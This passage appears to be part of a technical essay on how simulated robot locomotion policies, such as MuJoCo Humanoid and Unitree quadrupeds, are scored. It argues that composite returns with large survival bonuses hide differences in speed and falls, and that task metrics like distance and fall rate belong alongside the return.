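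The code may add the bonus to every component, much as the library adds the control cost to the other objectives in a two-component version of Hopper. If so, Hopper's weighted sum would contain a bonus of 1 × (1 + 0 + 0.001) = 1.001, almost exactly the original value. But Humanoid's would contain 5 × (1.25 + 0.1) = 6.75, so the stated weights would still not recover the original reward. Worse, the Humanoid component labelled as velocity would equal 5 when the robot wasn't moving.

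A user can check whether MO-Humanoid's first component is speed by leaving the motors off for the first step, while the robot is still upright, and reading the components. Until then, it isn't safe to assume that it is.

### Speed multiplied by survival

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) had language models write rewards for Hopper and HalfCheetah. They scored the robots separately from the training reward, multiplying mean forward velocity by mean survival. Eureka's original tests similarly used forward progress as a separate fitness score.

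A robot that stands still scores zero, however long it stays up. If survival means the fraction of the 1,000 steps completed, then the score for a single episode is the distance covered divided by the full episode time, so a robot that falls scores the same as one that stops at the same point and stays upright.

The best Hoppers in the comparison scored 1.82 with ROOT's reward and 1.71 with the reward from CARD, another method, while Eureka's scored only 0.19. ROOT's standard deviation was 0.45, so its lead over CARD could easily be due to chance. The standard deviations also cover only repeated tests of one chosen policy per method, not repeated searches for a reward.

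The score doesn't show how much speed and survival each contribute. A Hopper scores 1 if it hops at 1 m/s for the whole episode, or if it moves at 4 m/s and falls a quarter of the way through. Multiplying averages across episodes also creates a bias. If half of the episodes are of each kind, every episode scores 1, but the mean velocity is 2.5 m/s and the mean survival is 0.625, so the product is 1.56. Averaging the distances avoids this bias.

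Sadikoglu and colleagues also had three vision-language models rate videos of the robots for posture and coordination on a scale from 1 to 5. The instruction for HalfCheetah was to run as fast as possible. The HalfCheetahs from ROOT and from a method called LAPP both received 4.33, though ROOT's scored 6.99 for speed times survival and LAPP's only 3.42. Video ratings can detect an odd gait that a speed measurement would miss, but they can't replace that measurement.

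### Counting the time after a fall

Many quadrupeds train to follow a commanded speed instead of running as fast as they can. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well they do so with a formula that penalizes falls:

tracking error with fall penalty = (εk + (K − k)) / K

Here K is the full episode length, k is the step at which the robot falls, and ε is its average percentage error up to then. Every step after the fall counts as an error of 100%. A robot with a 10% error that falls halfway through gets an overall error of 55%. One that stands still when told to walk gets 100%, the same as one that falls immediately.

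This corrects the flaw in ANYmal's task reward, since collapsing early no longer lowers the total error. But the correction works only if no error can exceed 100%. A robot that runs at 3 m/s when told to walk at 1 m/s has an error of 200%, so without a cap it would improve its score by falling. Very low target speeds cause the same problem, because even a small deviation is a large percentage of the target.

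An error of 55% could also come from a robot that never falls but tracks the command badly. The formula requires a target speed, which the standard benchmarks don't have. Anyone applying it to Humanoid would have to choose one, and that choice could determine the ranking.

### Cost of transport

Cost of transport measures how economically a robot moves. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, defined it as

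E / (Mgd)

where E is the mechanical work of the joints, M the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and d the horizontal distance. A value of 0.28 means that moving one metre forward takes 28% of the energy needed to lift the robot one metre.

The table compares three of the several reward versions used to train a Unitree Go2 quadruped, with results averaged over 12 seeds. Operational limits are bounds on quantities such as joint torque, joint speed and body tilt.

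| Version | Velocity error | Terrain level reached | Cost of transport | Steps that break an operational limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward with many terms | 0.22 m/s | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |
| Their method without the energy penalty | 0.17 m/s | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.86% |
| Their full method | 0.19 m/s | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.50% |

The version without the energy penalty followed commands best and handled the hardest terrain, but used a bounding gait that took four times as much energy per metre. A composite score could rank either version first, depending on the weights.

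Cost of transport does not account for speed or falls, so a slow robot that soon topples over can have an excellent value. It is also unreliable when the robot hardly moves. The ratio is undefined for a motionless robot, because both the joint work and the distance are zero. A robot that steps in place does a lot of work over a tiny distance, so its ratio is enormous, which at least makes the problem visible. One version tested by Kordos and colleagues, which could not sense the terrain, walked too little for a meaningful estimate, so they left out its figure. They marked the gap in their results, which is important because dropping such robots silently would make the average look better.

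### Success by distance

A simpler option is to count successful episodes. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained five quadrupeds on varied terrain and counted an episode as successful if the robot never fell and finished at least a set distance from where it started. The distance was one metre for the reference robot and scaled with size for the others.

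A robot can't pass this test by standing still or stepping in place. But one that walks just past the mark and stops counts the same as one that goes ten times as far, and a fall on the last step makes an otherwise good run count as a failure. The threshold also determines how well the test separates algorithms. On random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, the 14 training methods had success rates from 24.6% to 64.0% with the Unitree Go1, but from 14.1% to 17.9% with the robot Spot, a range too narrow to show much about which method is better.

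Average success rates can also be misleading. With one of the other robots, Gilewicz and colleagues found that a method averaging 70.3% was not significantly worse than the best one, while a method averaging 90.2% was. The first method's five seeds varied too much for the test to detect a difference (their standard deviation was 26.4 points), while the second method's seeds were nearly identical. Plotting each seed would make this clear.

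### Speed among the survivors

Average speed depends on which robots are included. If 90 out of 100 robots fall within a second and the other 10 walk at 1 m/s, the average speed of those still standing is 1 m/s, even though the policy fails 90% of the time.

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, measured speed this way but also reported falls. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate recorded walking and measured its speed between 5 and 10 seconds into the episode, excluding robots that fell before then. The table shows four of the methods they tested from a fixed starting pose.

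| Method | Falls in 1,024 episodes | Speed late in the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Their method | 129 | 0.338 m/s |
| Their method without one training component | 243 | 0.147 m/s |
| Adversarial motion priors | 0 | 0.000 m/s |
| Average of matched expert movements | 0 | 0.000 m/s |

The two methods that never fell hardly moved. A reader who saw only the falls would rank them first.

Excluding early falls made little difference here, since at least 61 of the 64 robots in each speed sample contributed. The choice of time period mattered more. Across all 1,024 episodes, the first method covered an average of 2.97 metres and the second 2.42, or 0.32 and 0.27 m/s when divided by the average episode length. The second method was about 16% slower over the whole episode but 57% slower in the later period. The ranking of the methods is tentative because Zou and colleagues used one training seed, but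 for these robots the size of the gap clearly depends on the period measured.

A composite return sometimes reveals that a robot is standing still. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) let an AI agent run more than 70 training experiments on a quadruped. Two of the policies had high survival rates, but one walked, with a velocity error below 0.3 and a reward above 60, while the other stood still, with an error above 1.4 and a reward below 10. The rewards were far apart because that project's reward gave much more weight to following the commanded speed. The problem with Humanoid's return is the size of its survival bonus, not that it adds terms together.

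### Two Humanoids with a return of 5,500

A slow Humanoid-v5 policy and a fast one can earn the same return. If the slow robot walks at 0.4 m/s for all 1,000 steps of every episode, it earns 5.5 points per step, ignoring the costs. If the fast robot runs at 4 m/s and always falls after 550 steps, it earns 10 points per step, so both have a return of 5,500.

| Measure | Slow and steady | Fast and falling |
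|---|---|---|
| Return | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Survival bonus | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| Forward reward | 500 | 2,750 |
| Speed while upright | 0.4 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Distance | 6 m | 33 m |
| Fall rate | 0% | 100% |
| Speed × survival | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Error with fall penalty, target 4 m/s | 90% | 45% |
| Error with fall penalty, target 0.4 m/s, capped at 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Success at 5 m without a fall | yes | no |

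The components already separate the two policies, and speed, distance and fall rate make the difference easy to understand. The combined measures rank the policies differently. The fast one scores better on speed times survival, the slow one scores better on success by distance, and either can score better on tracking error, depending on the target.

Distance and speed are still not enough without the fall rate. A third policy might also run at 4 m/s, but fall after 100 steps in half of its episodes and last all 1,000 in the other half. Its returns of 1,000 and 10,000 would again average 5,500, and its distances of 6 and 60 metres would average 33. Its average episode length, speed and distance would all match those of the fast policy in the table, but its fall rate would be 50% instead of 100%. Someone trying to fix the robot would want to know this, because the third policy can already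 run for the full 15 seconds and only needs to do so more reliably.

### Does a benchmark need to measure walking?

A defender of the composite return could answer that benchmarks exist to compare learning algorithms. Every algorithm gets the same reward, so the one with the highest return is the best optimizer, whether or not the robot walks well.

If researchers conclude only that one algorithm reached a higher return than another on Humanoid-v5, the survival bonus does not undermine that conclusion. Standing still for 5,000 points is a local optimum, and escaping it is a fair test of an algorithm.

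But, as the example shows, it doesn't justify inferring better walking from a higher return. It also doesn't show that any fixed reward will do. Milano and Nolfi found that a survival bonus led an evolution strategy to produce agents that stood instead of walking, while the same bonus helped PPO. Voelcker and colleagues found that algorithms that did well on one version of Hopper could earn nothing on the other. A ranking of algorithms under one reward is therefore weak evidence about their ranking under another, even when both rewards are meant to produce the same behaviour.

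Discounting weakens the argument further. With a discount factor of 0.99, the slow policy above has a discounted return of about 550 points from the start of an episode, and the fast one about 996. The paper would report a tie even though an algorithm that found the fast policy would have done much better on its training objective.

Ranking algorithms by speed alone would also be unfair, because an algorithm that gave up some speed to avoid falls, and so increased its training reward, would look worse than one that optimized that reward badly. In HEPO's results, policies trained on the task alone usually did worse at the task, which also suggests keeping the extra terms in training. It is better to leave the training reward as it is and report task metrics next to the return.

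### Is staying upright part of walking?

The same defender could add that the survival bonus isn't a shaping term, because a robot that falls over has failed to walk. Humanoid's official goal, which includes the words "without falling over", supports this view. A measure that ignored falls would leave out part of the task.

The goal does not specify the size of the survival bonus. One second upright is worth as much as 4 metres of forward movement in Gym, but was worth only 0.2 metres in rllab. The goal's wording also makes staying upright sound more like a condition than something to reward. One could apply that condition by comparing speeds only among policies that fall in, say, fewer than 5% of episodes.

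Kordos and colleagues offer some indirect support for treating requirements as conditions. They enforced the operational limits by cutting off future reward with a probability that grew with the size of the violation. In a variant, they subtracted ordinary penalties from the reward. Only one of the three penalty weights they tried produced a stable trot, and that version still broke the limits in 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.5% for the cutoff method. Exceeding these hardware limits is not the same as falling, but it is similarly difficult to find a workable weight for the survival bonus.

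Researchers who separate the task from the training reward still disagree about how to score falls. HEPO's task reward for Humanoid has no survival term, although a robot that falls still loses all its future progress. ROOT scores the robot's speed, reduced in proportion to the time lost. Gilewicz and colleagues count any fall as a complete failure. Each choice suits some purpose. A robot that carries people should probably never fall, while a simulated sprinter might be allowed to fall after the finish line. Since the right balance between speed and avoiding falls depends on the use, a separate fall rate is more useful than a bonus that fixes the balance in advance.

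Task metrics can also miss things that people care about. Sadikoglu and colleagues used several methods to train Ant to crawl sideways like a crab. The robot trained with ROOT matched the intended pattern of foot contacts 48% of the time, compared with 65% for a robot trained with another method. But when people compared videos of ROOT's robot with videos from the other methods, they preferred ROOT's more often than not. The researchers concluded that the contact measure does not fully capture what people mean by crawling like a crab.

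### Keeping old results comparable

An advantage of the composite return over a new metric is its decade of published scores. A paper that reported only speed would be hard to compare with earlier work. The newer metrics are also hard to compare with one another because each group defines its own.

There is no need to give up the return, and one extra number makes it much more informative. With the average episode length, a reader can convert an average return into an average distance. For Humanoid, the distance in metres is

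0.012 × (average return − 5 × average steps + average costs)

Ignoring the costs, a return of 5,500 points corresponds to 6 metres travelled if the episode lasts 1,000 steps and 33 metres if it lasts 550. This calculation remains exact when the averages include both long and short episodes, unlike multiplying mean speed by mean survival time.

Readers can therefore estimate distance from any older paper that reports episode length along with return, although uncertainty in the costs makes the estimate inexact. For Hopper and Walker2d, that uncertainty is at most 5 centimetres per full episode. For Ant, which has a much heavier control cost, it could be as much as 200 metres, so papers need to report the cost too. Readers can't recover the fall rate from these averages, but researchers who saved their trained policies can measure it by running new test episodes, without retraining.
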